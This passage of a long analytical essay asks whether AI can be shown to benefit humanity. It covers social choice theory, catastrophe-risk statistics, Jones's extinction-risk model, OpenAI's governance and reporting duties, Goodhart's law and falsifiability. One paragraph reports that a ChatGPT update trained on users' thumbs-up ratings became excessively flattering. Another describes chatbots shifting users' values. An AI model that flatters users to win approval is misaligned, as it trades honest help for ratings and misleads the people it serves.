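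Arrow's theorem is that if there are more than two alternatives, no method meets all five conditions.

Majority voting fails because its results can be circular. Suppose three people rank a fast introduction of AI, a slow one and no AI at all. The first ranks them fast, slow, none. The second ranks them slow, none, fast. The third would rather have no AI, but if it must come she wants the disruption over quickly, so she ranks them none, fast, slow. Two of the three prefer fast to slow, two prefer slow to none, and two prefer none to fast.

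But Arrow's theorem applies only when there are more than two alternatives, and the choice between a world with AI and a world without it has just two. Majority voting then meets all five conditions. In the example, the vote would be ninety to ten against AI. It would also be ninety to ten if the ninety lost one cent each and the ten escaped a fatal disease, so a voting method can meet Arrow's conditions without giving a sensible verdict. The theorem applies again when people compare several ways of introducing AI or sharing its proceeds.

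Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made "no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Suppose AI moves Ann up two steps on her scale of wellbeing and moves Ben down one step on his. The total rises by one step if their steps are equal, but falls by one of Ann's steps if each of Ben's equals three of hers. Without some way to compare their steps, the sum has no meaning. Averaging answers to Gallup's ladder question therefore requires assuming that a step means about the same in Malawi as in Singapore.

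Sen investigated what becomes possible if we can compare different people's well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several cases. Each kind of comparison below allows at least one rule that meets the equivalents of Arrow's conditions.

| What we can compare between people | A rule this allows | Verdict when ten gain $1,000 and ninety lose $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None, with more than two alternatives | None |
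| Who is worse off | Maximin | AI makes things worse |
| Whose gain or loss is larger | Utilitarian sum | Worse, if wellbeing depends on log income |
| Who is below a fixed line | Counting the people below it | Depends on the line |
| All of these | Priority to the worse-off | Worse, if wellbeing depends on log income |

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this richer information the most promising escape from Arrow's result. Another is to drop independence, as the *Borda count* does. It gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking, so the order of two options can change when someone changes her mind about a third. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, accepts that methods like this refute a narrow version of the claim that we must compare people's welfare, but defends a broader version. The Nobel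 Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen pointed out that economists who refuse to make such comparisons can't draw any interesting conclusions about inequality.

Comparing people's health or capabilities is easier to defend than comparing their feelings, because a doctor can tell which of two patients is blind but nobody can feel both patients' pleasures. Choosing to compare health or capabilities is still a judgement about what matters.

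### When AI changes the values

All these rules take people's values as given, but AI may change those values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) calls it *performative target shift* when an AI system influences the preferences and values by which people later judge it. For example, widespread contact with AI systems may gradually make people more willing to let AI act on its own.

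This matters for measurement. Suppose AI raises a society's score for income from 5 to 7 and lowers its score for friendship from 7 to 4. People care about the two equally at first, but after years of using AI they care twice as much about income as about friendship.

benefit by the old values = (7 + 4) − (5 + 7) = −1

benefit by the new values = (2 × 7 + 4) − (2 × 5 + 7) = +1

The incomes and friendships are the same in both calculations. If we judge by the new values, a technology can count as beneficial just because it changed what people value. Judging by the old values rules out the possibility that people have learned something, as many did when they came to accept that women should have careers. A cautious evaluator could require a gain by both sets of values, and AI would not meet that requirement here.

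Großmann discusses a reply by Gabriel and Keeling, who would align AI with principles produced by a fair process instead of with a fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. For instance, a citizens' assembly could choose the weights for income and friendship before the results come in, but years of talking to chatbots might already have influenced its members' views.

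There is some experimental evidence that chatbots can affect people's priorities, at least briefly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) ran a preregistered study (one whose plan is recorded in advance) with 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, participants read about someone's dilemma, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. They then wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round only, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

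After these conversations, participants gave personal goals more priority relative to social ones than the control group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The shift came mainly from values such as achievement and power, while people's unadjusted ratings of concern for others barely changed. By the next round, which involved no AI, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared.

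The 50 people in the control group had also read AI-written text about the dilemma. The study therefore compares talking to a chatbot with reading a fixed AI text, not with having no AI, and would not detect a shift in values that AI text caused equally in both groups. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time to think could explain part of the result.

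A shift that fades within one session isn't evidence that AI permanently changes what people want, and nobody has shown that such shifts accumulate over repeated conversations. Still, a company that surveys people about their values right after they use its chatbot may get different answers than it would an hour later.

### Whether humanity has a single objective

Some researchers think the search for a rule is misguided because humanity has no common objective. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) point to wars, colonialism and environmental destruction as evidence that people pursue conflicting goals. They imagine AI that enriches the top 0.01 per cent while entrenching poverty elsewhere, and argue that whether this is good depends entirely on whose welfare we consider. They also cite Arrow's theorem as showing that no definition of society's best interest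 can be fair, consistent and non-dictatorial.

Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use nothing but rankings and must work for every possible combination of them. The Institute for New Economic Thinking suggests that people's subjective rankings may be too little information for judging a society's welfare. Sen's *Social choice and social welfare* argues that the theorem has strengthened reasoning about collective decisions rather than undermining it.

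A more radical objection is that only individuals, not societies, make choices. The New York Review of Books attributes this view to the philosopher Robert Nozick and describes the economist James Buchanan as another fierce critic of the idea of a "social choice". But humanity can benefit from something without having a mind or making choices, just as clean water can improve the health of the people in a town even though the town isn't a person.

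People who disagree about values can also agree about particular changes. Suppose AI gives each of the ninety poorer people $500 and costs each of the ten richer people $1,000. Most people gain, the worst-off gain, total income rises by $35,000, and the sum of log incomes rises by about 8.5. The claim that AI benefits humanity is false here only if it means that nobody loses.

A general test for this kind of agreement is to add up incomes from the poorest person upwards, with AI and without it. If the running total is higher with AI at every step, AI is better under every rule that treats people alike, counts extra income as good and gives a poorer person's extra dollar at least as much weight as a richer person's. The change with the $500 gains passes this test. The original example fails at the first step because the poorest person has $4,950 instead of $5,000, even though the final total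 is higher.

Sornette and colleagues accept that life expectancy and material productivity have risen despite conflicts over values, but they attribute the appearance of long-run progress to survivorship bias and selective aggregation. Selective counting is a danger, but it doesn't explain away the millions of children saved by vaccines, which is a gain under almost any rule for adding up benefits and harms. If AI did something similar for most of the world, people could recognize the benefit without agreeing on a complete theory of welfare. But if AI brought large gains to some people and losses to many others, they would need to choose between rules, and they couldn't make that choice just by collecting better data on incomes.

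## Rare catastrophes and the length of time counted

All the rules for adding up gains and losses start from a list of how people's lives turn out. A list of actual outcomes leaves out disasters that could have happened but didn't, and if it is drawn up today, it also leaves out AI's later effects on people.

A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has saved himself a long walk. He still made a bad decision, because he might have killed someone. Suppose AI has a 99 per cent chance of making everyone's life 5 points better and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, a loss of 1,000 points each. Weighting both possibilities by their probabilities gives

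0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05

In 99 cases out of 100, though, nobody dies and every survey shows a gain of 5 points. It would then be true that AI has benefited humanity so far, even though developing it wasn't worth the risk. To judge whether the risk was worth taking, we need the probability of the disaster, which we can't learn by surveying people who escaped it.

### Four years without a catastrophe

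In the four years or so since OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale of a world war. Let p be the probability of one in any given year. If p is the same every year and the years are independent, then

chance of four clean years = (1 − p)⁴

By the usual convention, the record excludes a value of p at 95 per cent confidence if that value would have given four clean years less than a 5 per cent chance. The limit is therefore

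p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Four years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only annual probabilities above about 53 per cent. The annual risk could still be higher than people would accept from a power station.

| Annual probability of catastrophe | Chance of four clean years | Clean years needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 299 |
| 5% | 81% | 59 |
| 10% | 66% | 29 |
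| 20% | 41% | 14 |
| 53% | 5% | 4 |

The 53 per cent is an upper limit, not an estimate of the danger, which may be tiny. Counting the four clean years as 1,461 clean days doesn't lower it, because the limit becomes about 0.2 per cent a day, which compounds to the same 53 per cent over a year.

Doctors have this problem with new treatments. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of patients and gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent. The old agent's known risk was only 0.15 per cent, so 167 clean cases couldn't show that the new one was as safe. (The shortcut needs a sample of more than about 30, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. For four years it would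 give 75 per cent instead of 53.)

Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the record with what doctors already know. If doctors expect the new agent to resemble the old one, the estimated risk after 167 clean cases falls to about 0.02 per cent. But with little data, the estimate depends heavily on prior beliefs. For AI, four clean years are good evidence against very high annual risks but barely help in choosing between smaller ones. Someone who initially thought annual probabilities of 1 and 2 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only 51 to 49. If the two the person started with were 1 and 50 per cent, they should now be 94 per cent sure of the lower figure.

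The calculation also assumes that the years are alike, but AI is changing too fast for that. A clean record with the chatbots of 2023 is weak evidence about the much more capable systems of 2026. If the probability of catastrophe had doubled every year, four clean years would be compatible with a probability of up to 87 per cent in the fourth. The years may not be independent either, because several generations of models could share a flaw that does no harm until the models become more capable. The danger could also fall as developers learn to build safer systems, but the clean years alone can't show whether it is rising or falling.

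### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that survivors' records are especially misleading about disasters that could have killed everyone. Suppose that 50 of 100 worlds suffer an enormous volcanic eruption that humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. People remain in 5 of those worlds and in all 50 of the others. Only 5 of the 55 inhabited worlds, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past, although the true probability was 50 per cent. If the eruption always killed everyone, no inhabited world would have one in its past, however likely it had been.

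In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom warned that Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security. They used the ages of planets to avoid this bias and estimated that natural events destroy a planet like ours at most once in a billion years.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence of safety. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that our world is as dangerous as those 100 or has no such eruptions at all. People survive in 55 per cent of dangerous worlds and in every safe one, so survival lowers the probability that ours is dangerous from 50 per cent to

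0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 1) ≈ 35%

Survivors of a dangerous world see fewer disasters than the true risk would suggest, but the fact that they survived also makes it less likely that their world is dangerous. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out, so the historical record is a fairly reliable guide to the risk. One commenter on Rose's (2024) forum post about Thomas's paper compared survival to dry weather. A day without rain should make you think it less likely that you live in a rainy place, and a year without extinction should lower your estimate of the danger in the same way. Another commenter found that the answer can change if there are many inhabited planets, though in his example it moved only from about 36 to 38 per cent.

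The dispute matters little for AI. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that deep history is generally uninformative about dangers that humans create. The bias also concerns only disasters that leave few or no survivors, so an AI-designed epidemic that killed 50 million people would still appear in every country's statistics. Four years without a catastrophe exclude only annual probabilities above 53 per cent if Thomas is right, and they exclude even less for extinction if he is wrong.

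### How much risk the gains could justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has calculated how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, published the model, and the figures here come from his 2023 working paper of the same name. In its simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

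annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or 6 times annual consumption. If AI carries a 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe, its cost is 6 per cent of consumption and its gain is 10 per cent, so people should use it. If the risk is 2 per cent, the cost rises to 12 per cent, which exceeds the same gain, so they should stop at once.

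As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to another year's growth. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, they should stop once a year of life is worth 10 times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones (2025), a set of slides, gives the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which nobody needs. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and people should continue for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much. By then they would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57 per cent more consumption and a total risk of 4 per cent.

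A second version has a single risk of extinction at the start, and AI may also reduce deaths from other causes. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, a year of life has a value of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. That is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with unlimited wealth. Adding up all future years gives

welfare = 7 ÷ (r + m) − 1 ÷ (r + m + g)

Here m is the annual death rate, g is growth, and r, which Jones sets at 1 per cent, is the discount rate minus the birth rate. Without AI, growth is 2 per cent and the death rate is 1 per cent, so welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. Growth of 10 per cent raises welfare to about 342. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 342 exceeds 325, so the risk must be below 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare rises to about 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent.

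| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives matter more than unlimited wealth when γ is 2 or 3, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra purchases do. But in the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, far beyond anything medicine has achieved. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and acknowledges that many would disagree. He leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer.

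The answer also depends on how much a person consumes. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times annual consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. At an annual risk of 2 per cent, that person should want AI to continue, while the average American should want it stopped.

Nobody has measured the risk itself. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10 per cent. Jones uses a baseline of 1 per cent over about a decade. With γ = 2 and no health benefits, developing AI would be justified at a risk of 1 per cent but not at 5 or 10 per cent. If AI halved the death rate, developing it would be justified at all three levels of risk.

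### When the losses come first

Even without any risk of catastrophe, the verdict can depend on how many years we count. Suppose a society's wellbeing is 10 points lower each year with AI than without it for the first ten years, while people lose jobs and retrain, and 6 points higher each year after that. The total effect is −100 after ten years and turns positive only in year 27. The productivity J-curve has a similar shape.

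A *discount rate* gives later effects less weight. At 5 per cent a year, a point of wellbeing in 50 years counts for about 0.09 points today, and at 2 per cent it counts for 0.37.

| Years counted | No discounting | 2% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −100 | −90 | −77 |
| 30 | +20 | −9 | −31 |
| 50 | +140 | +45 | −14 |
| 100 | +440 | +115 | −4 |

The total stays negative at 5 per cent however long we count. A researcher who uses 2 per cent over 50 years and one who uses 5 per cent will therefore disagree about whether AI is beneficial, even if they agree about every effect in every year. A short horizon would instead overstate AI's benefit if the good effects came first, as they may when a chatbot relieves loneliness at once but slowly weakens friendships.

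Economists have good reason to discount future money, since people will probably be richer later and an extra dollar will matter less to them. Discounting wellbeing itself is harder to justify, because a child's illness in 2076 will hurt as much as the same illness today. The best reason for a small discount is that future people may never exist, for example because of a nuclear war.

Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's model. With γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. People live longer while births continue at the same rate, so the population grows faster, and the model includes the wellbeing of the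 additional people.

### Whether "humanity" includes future people

That last result depends on counting people who would exist only if AI succeeded. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who are already alive. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without superintelligence. Under many of the assumptions he considers, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting.

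It is easy to see why. Suppose 8 billion people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either kill them all, with a probability of 80 per cent, or extend their lives to 400 more years. Their life expectancy would double:

0.2 × 400 = 80 years

In total, the living would gain 320 billion expected years of life. But suppose that without the catastrophe another 100 billion people would be born and live for 80 years each. An 80 per cent chance that they are never born is an expected loss of 6,400 billion years, twenty times the gain to the living.

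People who would count future generations argue that when a person is born matters no more morally than where. The word "humanity" also usually means more than the people alive at one time. If a company's product made everyone alive richer but left the Earth uninhabitable in 2150, few people would say the product had benefited all of humanity.

On the other side, someone who is never conceived isn't there to suffer a loss. Adding up the wellbeing of possible people also has odd results. Twenty people with a wellbeing of 5 have a higher total than ten people with 8 each, so a technology could count as beneficial by making the population larger and everyone in it worse off. Using the average avoids this, but then adding a happy person would count as a harm if she were slightly less happy than everyone else.

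A position between these two counts people who will exist whatever happens with AI, even if they aren't born yet, but doesn't treat it as a loss when someone is never born. It can count the harm of the uninhabitable Earth as long as the same people would be born either way. But a technology as influential as AI would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations hardly anyone would exist in both cases.

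In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that he had also planned to analyse the timing from the perspective of minimizing existential risk, and that a full judgement would have to include factors he left out. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly supporting a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

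Both sides could still support spending much more on safety. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if he gives no weight to future generations. The two sides would still disagree about whether AI itself is worth the risk, since a gamble that doubles the life expectancy of everyone alive can be very bad for the people who might come after them.

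## Why no existing body or index certifies broad benefit

No regulator, court or index gives an official verdict on whether AI benefits humanity, although the work of some could be mistaken for one. People who disagree about values can still accept an official verdict. For example, drug regulators approve medicines even though patients disagree about how much nausea a few extra months of life are worth.

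### What drug approval has that AI lacks

Certifying broad benefit would require a published standard, an outcome fixed in advance, an assessor independent of the developer, access to the data, and a test that the developer could fail. Drug approval has all of these. Before a large trial begins, the manufacturer names a primary endpoint, such as deaths within three years. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes guidance on the evidence it expects, has its own statisticians reanalyse the patient-level data, and can refuse approval.

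It matters that the manufacturer names the endpoint first, because anyone who checks enough outcomes will find a good one by luck. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to help on any one outcome. If the manufacturer checks 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks good is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, only 2 of 25 did. Other features of the trials may have changed too, but registration very likely contributed to so large a drop.

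No AI developer has specified which outcome it would measure to show that its AI "benefits all of humanity". A company can therefore cite its number of users one year, a productivity study the next and a wellbeing survey the year after that. Each figure may be accurate, but the company can pick whichever looks best.

Drug approval also has a much narrower scope. The FDA decides whether a medicine works for a specific condition at an acceptable risk. It has never certified that the pharmaceutical industry benefits humanity, and it isn't expected to.

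### How the instruments compare

A certifying body would have to get its evidence from somewhere, and every existing instrument has serious gaps.

| Instrument | Coverage | Counterfactual | Spillovers | Distribution | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Weak: one company's users | Weak: no view of life without AI | Weak: non-users are missing | Partial: compares countries, but seldom rich and poor users | Weak: the developer collects and analyses the data |
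| WTA surveys | Partial: American users aged 18 to 64 | Partial: users imagine losing AI while others keep it | Weak: people value only their own access | Partial: separate results for some groups, all in dollars | Strong: university researchers ask users directly |
| National accounts | Strong: the whole economy | Weak: AI is one cause among many | Partial: included in the total, but inseparable from other causes | Weak: totals don't record who gains | Strong: government statisticians |
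| Wellbeing surveys | Strong: users and non-users in most countries | Weak: users and non-users differ in other ways | Partial: included in the average, but inseparable from other causes | Strong: a separate answer from each person | Partial: Gallup wrote its AI questions in partnership with Microsoft |
| Behaviour benchmarks | Weak: simulated users | Weak: no comparison with life without the model | Weak: only the conversation counts | Weak: no real people to compare | Partial: outsiders can run them, but their creators choose the metrics |

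Combining existing measures doesn't show what would have happened without AI. For example, usage records and national accounts together show how many people in a country use AI and how much the country produces, but not how much it would have produced otherwise.

### The duty to report

OpenAI's business is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to report to its shareholders at least once every two years. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outside body certify it unless its charter or bylaws require this. Delaware law therefore doesn't require the annual public report that The Conversation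 describes.

The report must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the company's success. These contents would suit a certificate, but the board sets the objectives, chooses the standards and assesses itself. The law also requires much less than broad benefit, since a positive effect on a single category of people counts as a public benefit.

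Hardly anyone can challenge the board's choices in court. Directors have no duty to the intended beneficiaries, and only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company can sue over how the directors balanced the interests. In October 2025 OpenAI valued its nonprofit's stake of about 26 per cent at $130 billion. That put the whole company at about $500 billion, so shareholders would have needed about $10 billion in shares to sue. If OpenAI joins a stock exchange, $2 million in shares will be enough. But directors would still meet their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it.

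OpenAI has further duties because it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring in 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". This gives her an unusually good legal claim to speak for humanity, although she is elected by a state of about a million people. But the conditions she obtained concern who controls the company and who can stop an unsafe release, and none requires OpenAI to measure its benefit.

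The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". This duty to report annually and publicly comes from the agreement, not from Delaware's law on public benefit corporations. The wording implies that there will be progress to demonstrate, but the agreement sets no measure of progress and requires no auditor for the reports.

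California's attorney general can make OpenAI's nonprofit pay for outside experts, but only to review transactions such as a change of control. His office can also meet OpenAI's senior staff every quarter and must receive timely information about progress towards the mission. He could use those meetings to ask for evidence of benefit, but OpenAI would not have to publish its answers.

The first annual report was due around the end of October 2026. A month earlier, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that had criticized the restructuring, listed eight topics for the report to cover. All eight concern OpenAI's governance, including the powers of its safety committee and conflicts of interest on its boards. The topics are reasonable, but OpenAI could cover all of them without providing any evidence that people are better off.

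The safety committee can give a verdict that OpenAI won't like. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. The agreements give no committee a similar power over a model that is safe but does people no good.

### What the court decided

The trial in which Kolter testified did not settle whether OpenAI was serving its mission. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund the company, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. In May 2026 a California jury found that he had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the jurors did not rule on the merits. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the verdict form instructed jurors to skip the remaining questions if they found the claims too late.

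*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury's verdict was advisory but the judge adopted it. OpenAI's lawyer said afterwards that the company "has been and will continue to be faithful to that mission", but the court made no such finding.

A victory for Musk wouldn't have shown that OpenAI had failed to benefit humanity either. The question was whether OpenAI's leaders had formed a charitable trust with him and then broken it by restructuring the company. The answer wouldn't show whether their products helped or harmed people, since they could have broken a promise to a donor and still built something that helped billions. Musk said he would appeal. His separate case in Texas concerns competition between chatbots and will go to trial on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

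### Grants as evidence

OpenAI also pursues its mission by giving money away. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reports that the Foundation promised to give $1 billion within a year, after an earlier commitment of $25 billion with no time frame. According to the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), its recent grants include $50 million for 163 American nonprofits to spend as they see fit, an average of about $307,000 each.

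The grants may do a lot of good, but they are separate from the effects of OpenAI's products. A billion dollars is about 12 cents for each person on Earth. If ChatGPT made the average person even a dollar a year better or worse off, that would outweigh the grants. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that tax forms, which list a nonprofit's spending, are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI serves its charitable mission. He considered it equally important to ask whether "the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned".

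The Foundation does pay for strict tests of narrower claims. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. One project, OpenADMET, will hold blinded competitions to test whether AI models can predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. A model can fail such a test because chemists can measure the right answer, whereas the claim that AI benefits everyone has no similar answer to check it against.

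### Audits and national rankings

Audits of AI companies are not designed to certify broad benefit. The voluntary accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, so a company could pass even if its product is useless to most people.

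International indices mostly rate governments. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which covered 138 countries in its first edition in 2024, assesses factors such as laws, government programmes and the work of universities and campaign groups. Countries score higher for protecting people's rights when they use AI, but the index doesn't measure whether AI has made those people healthier or richer.

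*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for comparing the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. Public benefit is one part of the assessment, but each score depends on a provision in an official document. A government could therefore earn points for a plan to bring AI tutors to rural schools before any pupil has used one. Prabhakar and colleagues write that their framework "does not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes".

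### Goodhart's law

If a government adopted an index of AI's benefit and rewarded companies that scored well, the index might become less accurate. According to *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop tracking what it used to once people have a reason to push it up.

The vaccine fund Gavi, for example, used to pay poor countries $20 for each additional child who received three doses of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The payments depended on the governments' own counts. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared these counts with household surveys. Governments had reported about 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys implied only 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $289 million, although the surveys justified about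 $150 million.

Some of the difference may have come from bad record-keeping rather than deliberate exaggeration. Millions more children did get the vaccine, but anyone who relied on the official counts would have thought the programme nearly twice as successful as it was.

AI developers have already had a similar problem with users' ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model excessively flattering. It later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People tend to like praise as well as helpful answers, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter them.

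A certifier would have to publish its standard, and developers would then know exactly what to optimize. Benchmarks of a model's behaviour are the easiest measures to exploit, because a developer can train a model to pass them. Life expectancy is much harder to manipulate, but developers barely influence it, and changes in it are much harder to attribute to AI.

### Who controls the data

AI companies hold most of the detailed evidence on how people use AI. They decide which questions to study and which findings to publish, and they make more money if the public thinks their products are beneficial. Even if every figure they publish is correct, the overall picture could still be too favourable.

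Published trials made antidepressants look more effective than they were. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with what journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51 per cent) to be positive. Journals had published only 51 of the 74, and 48 of those (94 per cent) appeared positive. The drugs did work better than a placebo, but by less than the journals suggested. The comparison was possible only because manufacturers had to give the FDA their disappointing results too. AI companies have no general duty to hand over disappointing studies of how their products affect people's lives.

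The companies can reply that nobody else could have published the data, because conversations with a chatbot are private and most users wouldn't want a company to share them with every researcher who asked. The companies could also have published nothing, and we would know much less about how people use AI without these studies. Anthropic has released some unflattering results, including a success rate below half for its business records.

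This is a good defence of publishing the data, but it doesn't make the companies suitable judges of the benefit they provide. Drug manufacturers also run their own trials and own the results, and regulators can use those results because they also see the failures.

Paying outside researchers helps only in part. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reports that OpenAI is giving 14 outside projects a total of $1 million and up to $1 million in credits for its models. Some will study how workers and regions can share more broadly in the gains from AI. The researchers may well reach conclusions OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI chose the projects from more than 400 proposals. The grants also would not let the researchers check the company's own studies against the original conversations.

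## Whether evidence could show the claim to be false

To test the claim that AI benefits humanity, even an independent researcher with complete access to the companies' data would need to know what result would count against it. Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over when evidence refutes a theory. Their answers apply well to some versions of the claim, but no evidence could refute other versions.

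### Popper's criterion

In Vienna in 1919, Karl Popper noticed that his friends could explain almost anything with the theories they admired. Popper (1957), in *Science*, gives the example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. The psychologist Alfred Adler's theory explained both men's actions by feelings of inferiority, which made one need to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper came to see a weakness in what Adler's admirers considered a strength, that the theory always fitted, because a case can't support a theory that would have fitted the opposite case equally well.

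Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift when they looked in 1919, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and that a confirmation counts only if the theory could have failed the test.

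Many of the figures that people cite for AI's benefits would not count. Someone convinced that AI is good for workers can say that it has created jobs if employment rises, and that it has freed people from drudgery if employment falls. If productivity rises, they can say that the tools work, and if it dips, that firms must be at the bottom of the J-curve. Any one of these explanations may be correct, but a person who is ready to use all of them can explain any statistics, much as Adler could explain both men.

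Popper meant falsifiability to separate science from pseudoscience, not truth from falsehood. He didn't doubt that much of what Freud and Adler wrote was important. Likewise, AI may be making humanity much better off even if nobody has yet stated the claim in a form that evidence could refute.

### Blaming another assumption

Refuting a theory is harder than the eclipse example suggests. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. Newton thought that light consists of tiny particles. Combined with several other assumptions, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Something in Newton's optics was therefore wrong, but it might have been an assumption about how water acts on the particles rather than the idea of particles. Duhem compared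 the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart.

In symbols, H is the hypothesis, A is everything else that people assumed in making the prediction, and O is the predicted observation:

if H and A are both true, then O

O did not happen

so H and A are not both true

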